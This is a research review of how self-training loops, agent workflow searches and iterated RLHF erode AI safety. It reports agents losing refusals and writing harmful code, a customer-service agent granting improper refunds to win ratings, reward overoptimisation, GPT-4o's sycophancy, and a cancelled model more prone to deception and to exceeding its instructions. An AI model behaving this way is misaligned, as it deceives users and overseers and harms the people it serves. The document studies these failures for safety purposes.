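Shao and colleagues' most detailed record of model training comes from Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and then solves them. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a program runs the code to check each solution, so the model can't earn reward just by agreeing with itself. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The share of safe responses drifted downward during training, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards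 raised one model's safe rate from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level. One of the two was a base model, released without the usual safety training, so its decline may be a poor guide to what would happen to a finished assistant.

Absolute Zero has a bar in the same loose sense as GRPO, because only correct solutions earn reward. The correctness test stays the same throughout training, but the problems may become harder, since the model tries to invent ones it can learn from.

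A different experiment, using a program called AFlow, has the clearest bar. AFlow searches for a better workflow, the sequence of model calls that an agent makes to complete a task. Shao and colleagues ran the search for 20 rounds on HumanEval coding problems and kept the workflow with the highest score. They then tested it on requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. Refusals fell from 36.3 per cent with the original one-step workflow to 5.6 per cent with the selected one. Attack success, the share of requests that produced working harmful code, rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

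The winning workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three solutions independently and then had the model choose among them. The model tended to choose the more detailed solution, and in one case it preferred code that contacted an attacker's server to code that only printed a message saying so. Choosing among three attempts could by itself account for most of the lost refusals. If the attempts refused independently and the model always chose code over a refusal, the refusal rate would fall from 36.3 per cent to 4.8 per cent (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6 per cent. Attempts at the same request probably tend to agree, so the true contribution may well be smaller.

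The AFlow result therefore involves selection at two levels. The search selected workflows by their coding scores, and the workflow it found selects among answers every time it runs. The search could produce harmful behaviour without selecting for it directly, because drafting several solutions and choosing the fullest one presumably helps with ordinary programming too. An instruction to consider safety when choosing an answer raised refusals only to 13.1 per cent.

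The largest drop in refusals came from an agent with no obvious acceptance bar. SE-Agent, running on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder, worked through three rounds of real software problems and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues describe no score that a strategy needed to enter the agent's memory. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the harmful coding requests without memories and 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its prompt. Attack success rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. With the strategies, a quarter of the requests led to a response that was neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in working harmful code. Telling the agent that its memories were reference material it did not have to follow brought refusals back up to 66.9 per cent and attack success down to 13.1 per cent.

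Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, the agent's safety held steady until about the sixtieth and then collapsed. Between the fiftieth and sixtieth, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This memory system had no bar either, since it stored failures as well as successes, but the ratings had an effect similar to a bar's because the agent used them to choose which past actions to copy.

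None of these experiments varied the acceptance bar. For AFlow, the researchers could have done so with fairly little extra work by running the same safety test on lower-scoring workflows that the search had already produced. If those workflows refused just as rarely, selection for the highest score would not explain the drop in refusals.

### What loops do without a filter

A self-training loop that keeps every output gives a baseline for the effect of a filter. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, used such loops to test whether a model's tendencies grow when it learns from its own output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They fine-tuned models on a small set of examples to give them one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and general misalignment. Each trained model then wrote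 new text, which they used to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, and they repeated this for several cycles. Another model scored how strongly each version showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

Traits mostly faded or stayed the same. When the models learned from free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. In the chat experiments, 24 starting examples of superstitious optimism led to amplification in some runs, but with 26 the trait nearly disappeared by the sixth cycle. The researchers repeated an amplifying 24-example run ten times from the same first model with new random seeds, and the trait grew in none of them. Sycophancy grew in five of ten such repeats. When they also retrained the first model, it never grew.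 Models whose traits grew in these two settings usually became less coherent, and one eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

This is close to what the 1/q limit predicts. A loop that keeps every output has a q of 1, so perfect copying would leave each trait at the same average level, and imperfect copying would tend to weaken it. The rare increases look largely like sampling noise. Some of the clearest increases occurred with only 30 documents per cycle, and the same traits held steady or faded with 50 documents.

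The exception was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to train a model to make the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. Roe and colleagues always labelled the newest model's replies as preferred over the original model's, to imitate users who keep liking the latest version, and they carried the weights forward from cycle to cycle. Traits grew reliably across many settings, and the replies stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became very short. Every cycle pushed the model further from the original in the direction it had already moved. Restarting from the original model each time mostly removed the effect. The researchers did not see the same growth when they carried the weights forward with ordinary fine-tuning, so carrying them forward was not enough by itself.

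These results are reassuring about plain imitation, but the experiments used small datasets, single-turn prompts and only 12 test questions per trait, and they began with traits that the researchers had deliberately instilled. More importantly for rising bars, the experiments did not use a score to select which outputs to keep. A filter that favours confident replies could strengthen a trait that would fade under unfiltered copying. Restarting would not prevent this, because the accepted data would still carry the trait.

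In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found a much more worrying loop, again with no acceptance bar. In self-distillation, one model plays both teacher and student. The teacher sees an extra piece of text, and the student learns to give the same response without seeing it. They used 20 harmful requests that the models at first declined or answered safely. The extra text was a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". After each update, the changed model became the next teacher.

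The models gradually began to comply with unsafe requests. When the extra text was "Excellent", compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 such requests, rose from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters. Praise from simulated users for the model's refusals had a weaker effect, raising Qwen3's compliance to as much as 64 per cent. When the extra text was "Do not help with my request", compliance stayed about level or fell. Results for mathematics and instruction-following hardly changed, so a gate that tested only those abilities would have given no reason to reject the unsafe versions.

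The headline figures describe the worst point of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the stage at which compliance was highest on a separate set of questions, excluding models that had begun to produce nonsense. Random harmless prompts did not cause the effect, but it did appear when the researchers picked the harmless prompts whose training updates pushed the model most strongly towards unsafe answers. Compliance then reached 83 per cent for Qwen3.

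The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. In Roe and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning, each new model copied the last, and nothing repeatedly pushed the weights in one direction. In both continual DPO and self-distillation, every round pushed the weights in a similar direction, adding to the changes from earlier rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the harmless phrase slightly shifts the first few words of a response, where much of a model's safety training takes effect, and that repetition magnifies the shift. A rising filter can also push the weights steadily in one direction if the same unscored quality helps outputs pass in every round.

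Safety can fall even without repetition. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a case in which fine-tuning a safety-trained model on 100 random harmless examples raised attack success from zero to 83 per cent. Using the 100 examples whose updates conflicted least with safety still raised it to 54 per cent. A fall in safety during filtered self-training could therefore come from the fine-tuning, with the filter contributing little or nothing.

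The choice of what to score can also improve safety. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a model judge its own responses against a written specification of how it should behave, then trained it on those judgements. The model became safer, including in situations unlike those in training. It set its own bar, as in the majority-vote experiments, but this bar was a direct measure of safety based on the written specification.

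### SEABench and the search for failures

Researchers have begun to build benchmarks for agents that change themselves. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists MemEvoBench, which tests harmful changes in memory, and EVOMAL, which follows agents over five rounds as they create skills that later cause harm. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) most directly compares an agent that edits its harness with an identical one that doesn't.

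Their agent works as a personal assistant for a fictional user, with access to email, calendars, health records and finances. In each of 48 sequences, it first completes five ordinary tasks and may rewrite one part of its harness (its instructions, memory or tools) in response to feedback. The researchers then switch off the rewriting and set five more tasks. Each has a safe solution, but a habit that was useful earlier could do harm. For example, an agent that has learned to gather complete information for a medical appointment might send the same details to an employer.

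Across three recent models, the self-editing agents completed 47.2 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the unchanged agents. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged agents failed none. Tools were the riskiest part to rewrite, with failures in 56 per cent of tests, compared with 39 per cent for instructions and 37 per cent for memory. One rewritten tool removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

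The zero is a product of the method, because Das and colleagues started from tests that the unchanged agent passed, then reworded them over several attempts to find versions on which only the edited agent failed. This is a reasonable way to show that such failures exist, but it can't show how common they are. When the researchers counted every version they tried, the edited agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the unchanged agents failed 833 of 3,435 (24 per cent). That is a gap of 8 percentage points, compared with 44 in the headline figures. Even the smaller gap probably overstates the difference in ordinary use, because the researchers were searching for failures by the edited agent.

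SEABench has an acceptance rule, though not the kind a developer would use. An ordinary task normally entered the sequence only if the agent completed it and wrote an update relevant to the safety behaviour being tested. The agent's new state then carried over to the next task, and the researchers discarded the states from rejected versions. The rule thus favoured updates that were both useful and relevant to a possible failure. The standard for completing a task stayed at 4 on a five-point scale, and no run compared it with a stricter one.

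One result suggests that a stricter standard could sometimes improve safety. The edited agents completed more of the later tasks in eight of the nine combinations of model and harness part. The exception was Kimi K2.5 with rewritten tools, where completion fell by 12.5 percentage points and safety failures also appeared. A gate that required better performance on a varied set of later tasks would probably have rejected those tools and so prevented the unsafe behaviour.

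## Iterated RLHF, where the judge changes along with the model

In ReST, human ratings stopped improving while the reward kept rising, and the reward model never changed. In iterated RLHF, developers also retrain the reward model. They collect human preferences between replies from the current language model, train a new reward model on those preferences, optimise the language model against it, and repeat the process with replies from the improved model.

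Most versions of this loop never discard a reply for scoring too low. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares each reply's reward with an estimate of the model's usual reward, then makes better replies more likely and worse ones less likely. As with the group average in GRPO, the level a reply has to beat rises as the model improves. In iterated RLHF, the meaning of the scores also changes every round.

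### What a score means after retraining

A reward model learns from comparisons between replies, so nothing in its training fixes where zero lies. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose the first reward model gives reply A a score of 3 and reply B a score of 2. The difference of 1 predicts that people prefer A 73 per cent of the time. A retrained model that scores them −0.5 and −1.5 makes the same prediction, but a bar at 2.5 would keep A under the old model and reject both replies under the new one. A reward model that is more confident about the same preference might also widen the gap to 2 points, which predicts that people prefer A 88 per cent of the time.

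*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) rescales each reward model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before comparing them. This removes arbitrary differences in zero point and spread. But 0 then marks the average reply in whatever sample the researchers scored, and that average rises if the model being trained is improving. A bar that keeps a fixed share of replies, as in RAFT, avoids the problem.

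Retraining the reward model can also change how it ranks answers. Suppose the first reward model overrates long answers. Optimisation makes answers longer, people comparing them start to pick the shorter one, and the next reward model stops rewarding length. The same long answer now gets a lower, more accurate score. Developers therefore can't measure progress by comparing rewards from different rounds, and need a held-out score from a judge that stays the same.

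### Why high scores are the least reliable

A reward model has few examples of very good replies to learn from. In each round of their experiment, Wolf and colleagues collected 1,000 new comparisons, or 2,000 replies. Only 20 of those replies are in the top 1 per cent, so a bar at that level relies on the scores with the least data behind them. Researchers at Anthropic first used the iterated loop in 2022 partly for this reason. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic's reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, which the Anthropic researchers attributed to a lack of data there.

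Optimisation then takes the model far outside the training data. Wolf and colleagues' models moved 50 to 200 nats from where they started, and sometimes further. A filter would have to keep only about two replies in 10²² to move a model even 50 nats. At that distance, the model writes replies that the original would almost never have produced, and the reward model's scores are guesses at how people would rate them.

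*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes what happens to true quality under best-of-N selection with a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, then

change in true reward = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. True reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that value of d, or four times the KL distance. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score has no sign of where the peak was.

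### Four rounds with a simulated human

Wolf and colleagues tested whether repeating the loop removes overoptimisation or only delays it. In place of human labellers, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the gold model. Its scores determined which reply in each pair was labelled better and also served as the measure of true quality. The language model had 410 million parameters. Most of the proxy reward models had 70 million, a hundredth the size of the gold model, so they could only approximate its preferences.

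The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating this kind of training. In each round, the current model wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the labels. They then ran 6,000 steps of PPO against the proxy. Every 300 steps, they measured proxy and gold reward on 2,000 instructions that the model had not seen. They ran each method for four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, though one configuration had only four seeds.

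They varied three parts of the loop. They trained each new reward model on the newest comparisons only, on an equal-sized mixture drawn from every round, or on all the comparisons pooled. They then ran PPO against the newest reward model or some combination of all of them. Each round of PPO started from the original model, the last trained model, or a blend of a previous starting point and the model trained from it.

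The model overoptimised badly in the first round. Beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats, gold reward fell below zero while the model continued to optimise the proxy reward. After four rounds, every method that restarted from the original model kept gold reward above zero, even at large KL distances. When the researchers also pooled all the comparisons, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design.

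Wolf and colleagues plotted these gaps as average scores, which can hide errors among the highest-scoring replies, so they also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions moved closer together as PPO went on, then moved apart again at large KL distances, most quickly in the first round. Retraining made the reward model reliable over a wider range, but hard enough optimisation still took the policy beyond that range.

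Pooling helped most, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. This is probably partly because the pooled reward model had four times as many comparisons in the fourth round as in the first. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, with the same amount of data and the same starting model. The difference was that the comparisons now came from a model that had already been through optimisation.

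Combining reward models was less useful. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the newest one alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

Whether a model could recover from early damage depended on where each round of training started, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable option. When the researchers carried the last model forward, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. When they used the same mixture of comparisons but restarted from the original model each round, gold reward improved every time. A better judge was therefore not enough to repair a model that an earlier judge had damaged. One reason is that long optimisation had made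 the model's replies less varied, which left PPO fewer alternatives to reinforce. Blending gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

The loop is not guaranteed to settle down. A reward model is stable if developers can optimise against it, retrain it on the results and get the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues discuss known conditions under which repeated retraining converges steadily to such a model. PPO generally breaks one of these conditions, which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the replies of the model trained on it.

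### Evidence against a steady squeeze

Wolf and colleagues' results are evidence against the simplest version of the squeeze hypothesis, which holds that rising bars reduce unmeasured quality a little more each round. According to the hypothesis, genuine improvements run out as the required score rises, so further gains increasingly come from exploiting the judge. Their models faced a rising standard for four rounds, yet overoptimisation shrank because each new judge had learned from the previous model's replies.

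The hypothesis fits better when something carries over between rounds. In the runs that kept the last trained model, losses from early rounds persisted after the judge had improved. Carrying models forward also did harm in Singh and colleagues' coding experiments and in Roe and colleagues' DPO loops. In all three cases, restarting from the original model removed much of the problem, but it meant repeating earlier training.

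Retraining may not improve safety as much as it improved gold reward. In the simulation, the gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results, so retraining could correct any error that the gold model could detect. Human labellers miss some errors. If they can't tell that a confident medical answer is wrong, or if they like being flattered, their new comparisons will teach the next reward model the same mistake. The reward model can then agree more closely with its labellers while the replies get worse. The experiment didn't measure safety separately, and its models were tiny by current standards, although earlier work had found that the size of the language model did not affect the shape of the overoptimisation curve.

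It also did not vary the acceptance bar. Every run had the same number of PPO steps, and no model was rejected for improving too little. The results show that retraining the judge can offset the effects of harder optimisation, but they do not show how much a higher bar would add to those effects.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iterated RLHF replaces its reward model every round without first checking that the new one is better. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) adds that check. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Practical versions replace proof with testing. An agent edits its code, and a search favours the edits that lead to better results. In biology, the Red Queen hypothesis is that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

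The system keeps an archive of workspaces, each containing agents that do a task and evaluators that grade it. Another agent edits the code in these workspaces to produce new versions. The researchers divide this search into epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the work of a given kind, so its scores are comparable. The search also produces challengers to that evaluator. At the end of the epoch, the challengers and the incumbent compete on a fixed reference set with known answers, such as Olympiad proofs that people have graded. A challenger replaces the incumbent only if it scores higher, so the judge also has to clear an acceptance bar, with a required gain of just above zero.

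The system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy. An evaluator's score is the fifth percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S is its number of correct judgements and F its number of wrong ones. Its true accuracy is probably higher than this score. An evaluator with 9 correct judgements out of 10 scores about 0.64, while one with 80 out of 100 scores about 0.73 because its record is longer, even though its raw accuracy is lower.

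A simple argument limits how bad a replacement can be. Suppose that every evaluator's estimated accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the reference set. The new evaluator has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the old one's. Its true accuracy may be η below its own estimate, and the old evaluator's may be η above its estimate. The new evaluator is therefore at most 2η less accurate than the old one:

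true accuracy of new ≥ true accuracy of old − 2η.

If η is 0.03, a replacement can lower accuracy by at most 0.06. If the system could test every candidate on the full reference set without error, η would be zero and each replacement would improve accuracy on that set. The guarantee applies only to qualities that the reference set covers.

After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on it, because the old and new scores reflect different standards. It keeps scores from other sources, such as software tests, and regrades old agents only when the search returns to them. Scores often drop at this point and then recover. When the researchers turned off the deletion, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, so the old scores were preventing the new standard from having much effect. To limit the amount of regrading, each epoch is longer than the last.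 If the total number of evaluations doubles between replacements, regrading uses at most twice the original evaluation budget, even if the system regrades everything.

The best evidence that it helps to change the judge along with the model comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. A coding agent developed with an evolving code reviewer solved 82.1 per cent of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for one developed with fixed evaluators. Both scores come from the benchmark's own tests, so a lenient reviewer could not have produced the difference.

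Results are harder to interpret where only other AI systems judge the work. The best evolved proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 from a panel of three AI graders, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The standard errors were about 0.4 points, so neither difference is reliable, but the evolved agent's apparent lead depended on that grader.

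In paper writing, the acceptance bar depends heavily on the judge. Four AI reviewers accepted 2, 29, 43 and 81 per cent of papers from one evolved writer. A reviewer developed by the older search method had accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To correct this kind of bias, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted AI and human papers at similar rates. It judged about 80 per cent of the human-labelled reference papers correctly, slightly fewer than the lenient reviewer did. With this second objective added, the guarantee applies to the combined score, so accuracy on the reference papers alone can fall by more than 2η.

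### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update passed review.

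The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

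Changes that look safe separately can combine badly. Suppose the combined reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 0.4 points, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.15 towards flattery. Any one of them alone leaves the honest reply 0.25 ahead, so training still discourages flattery. Together they put the flattering reply 0.05 ahead, so training begins to encourage it.

The candidate did well on OpenAI's offline tests, including those for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back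 an update with good test results because of a few subjective warnings, and it chose to launch.

The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that OpenAI had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter will score better in both training and the test. Testing on new users can detect a model that has learned only the preferences of particular people, but not one that has learned a preference most users share.

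OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' assessments and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first.

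This is a clear hidden tradeoff in a widely used product, but weak evidence about rising bars. The post-mortem describes a changed mix of rewards and a missing test, and does not mention a stricter performance requirement. It also reports no experiment that removes the changes one at a time from the final model, so the contribution of user ratings is still OpenAI's best guess.

### OpenAI's release review in November 2026

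OpenAI has since made its review more formal. On November 18, 2026, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to staff and external deployment to the public. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

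Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past work by Codex, the company's coding agent, to see how the new model would behave. Public release requires further alignment and safety tests, and outside organisations also test the most capable models. Reviewers check alerts from the period of staff use for changes in the model's behaviour. Because these alerts come from real work, they can reveal problems that benchmark designers did not anticipate.

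An internal Safety Advisory Group can examine decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice. According to the advocacy site Not For Private Gain (2026), the board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models.

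A recent decision shows what a separate safety test can add. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. But the model scored poorly on alignment tests. The company's head of safety systems said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

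A release rule based only on task performance might well have accepted that model. The case doesn't show why its alignment was worse, and a demand for higher performance is only one possible cause. Jackson supports the decision but objects to a private company making it. OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

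## How noisy tests push up the recorded bar

Every acceptance rule, including a release review, relies on scores from a finite test, and those scores are partly luck. When a candidate has to beat the best score so far, a lucky score can raise the recorded bar, and no later unlucky score will lower it. The bar can therefore rise while performance stays the same.

Suppose an incumbent and twenty challengers would each solve 60 per cent of the tasks that users bring, and a developer tests each of them on 16 tasks. If chance affects each score independently, the best of the 21 scores will be about 82 per cent on average. With 256 tasks, it will be about 66 per cent. The winner of a noisy comparison usually looks better than it is, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

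### A model of keep-if-better loops

Hu and Tang model a loop in which a language model rewrites an instruction. In each round, or generation, it writes K rewrites. The loop scores them and the incumbent on the same n items, called the selection set, and adopts the best rewrite if it beats the incumbent by any amount. This rule is known as greedy acceptance. In the model, each rewrite's score differs from the incumbent's by

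measured gain = true effect + shared error + individual error.

The true effect is how much the rewrite would change accuracy across all possible tasks. It varies between rewrites, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The shared error is the same for every rewrite in a generation, because all are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those items, every rewrite looks better than it is. The individual error differs from one rewrite to the next. In the model, all three parts are independent and normally distributed.

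Only items on which the rewrite and the incumbent get different results affect the measured gain. If their results differ on about 15 per cent of items, the variance per item is about 0.15, and the standard error e of the measured gain over n items is √(0.15/n). That is 9.7 percentage points for 16 items and 2.4 for 256.

The best of K rewrites overstates its gain, on average, by

overstatement = (1 − h) × σ × κ + average shared error.

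Here σ is the standard deviation of measured gains within a generation, after removing the shared error, and h is the fraction of that variance that comes from true effects. The factor κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four rewrites and 1.77 for sixteen. The average shared error is zero if the loop draws a fresh selection set.

For example, suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 7 points and half of the error variance is individual, which is close to what Hu and Tang measured. On 16 items, the individual error is 6.8 points, σ is 9.8 points and h is 0.51. The best of four rewrites looks 4.9 points better than it is, compared with only 0.4 points on 256 items.

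These averages include generations in which the best rewrite fails to beat the incumbent, so the rewrites that a loop adopts can owe even more to luck. For example, a loop might test a single rewrite that truly lowers accuracy by 9.7 points, which is one standard error on 16 items. The loop adopts it only if luck adds more than 9.7 points to its measured effect, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. In those cases luck adds an average of 14.8 points, or 1.53 standard errors, so the log records an average gain of about 5 points for a change that lowered accuracy by nearly 10. On 256 items, the same rewrite would need luck of more than four standard errors, which happens about three times in 100,000.

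A developer who knows how good rewrites tend to be can correct for this by setting a required gain. If the errors of different rewrites are independent, the best threshold for a single decision is

required gain = −μ × e²/s².

This is a Bayes threshold, because it combines the measurement with prior knowledge about rewrites. It rises when the average rewrite is more harmful (μ is more negative), when the test is noisier (e is larger) and when rewrites differ less in quality (s is smaller). If the average rewrite lowers the score by 7 points and s is also 7, the threshold is 13.4 points on a 16-item test and 0.8 points on a 256-item test. Greedy acceptance, with a threshold of zero, is best only if the average rewrite has no effect. When rewrites share an error, the full rule first shrinks each one's lead over its generation's average, then moves that average towards μ.

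### Reported gains and real ones

Hu and Tang tested the model on Qwen language models that rewrote their own one-sentence instructions. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each generation had four rewrites, and they used 600 held-out items to measure how much each change really helped.

The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. The average effect of these later rewrites ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points, so μ was always negative and greedy acceptance was, in theory, too lenient.

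The researchers planned the main study in writing before the first run and repeated each condition eight times. With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score on the selection set exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but not on GSM8K.

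Banking77 is the clearest example of a bar that rose without any improvement. With 16 items, the recorded score climbed by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points lower. If safety had also fallen in those runs, it would have looked in the log as if the loop had traded safety for performance, even though performance had not improved.

The problem also occurs with stronger starting instructions. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction, and started the prompt optimiser GEPA from its own best earlier program. The table compares average gains on the selection set with those on held-out items.

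| System and task | Selection items | Recorded gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop, TREC | 16 | 14.8 | −1.5 |
| Greedy loop, TREC | 256 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop, Banking77 | 16 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Greedy loop, Banking77 | 256 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

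Developers can correct the recorded gain with little extra testing. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias, and for loops with 16 selection items it cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average true gain in those loops was only 6.2 points, so developers often can't tell from a single audit of this size whether a loop has improved at all.

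Correcting the decisions was harder. With 16 items, a rule based on the Bayes calculation, with μ and s estimated from earlier runs, finished an average of 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance. Another rule, which chose a rewrite on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half, finished 1.6 points behind. Both differences could be noise. A conventional significance test did clearly worse on TREC, where the smaller model finished 7.4 points lower and the larger one 12.3. The test accepted only three changes in sixteen runs, so it rejected most of the real improvements along with the false ones.

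When Hu and Tang tested isolated decisions, drawing fresh items for each one, the Bayes rule beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it adopted a rewrite 8 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for greedy acceptance. That advantage disappeared over whole runs. One possible reason is that reusing a selection set already makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks.

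### Lock-in

Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, in which an incumbent that won through luck keeps its lucky score and every later candidate has to beat that score. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60 per cent gets 12 of 16 items right, for a recorded score of 75 per cent. A successor with a true accuracy of 70 per cent is better, but it needs at least 13 correct answers to win, which happens only about a quarter of the time if its luck is independent of the incumbent's. It would win more than four times in five if the bar were set at the incumbent's true accuracy.

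The extra hurdle is smaller for a successor that also gets right the items the incumbent answered correctly by luck. A rewrite that keeps most of the incumbent's wording may do so, in which case the inflated score is no obstacle. Lock-in therefore favours candidates that answer the test items much as the incumbent did over equally good candidates that work differently.

Incumbents' scores became inflated as the main study's greedy loops continued. Measured relative to the starting instruction, inflation with 16 items averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 in generations 11 to 20. With 256 items, it had reached only 1.7 points by the end.

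Inflated incumbents also appear to have been harder to beat. On 16 items, changes adopted in the first generation overstated their gains by an average of 9.1 points, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. Changes that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated theirs by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh items. Lock-in would produce this smaller overstatement, because the incumbent's lucky score offsets some of the candidate's luck.

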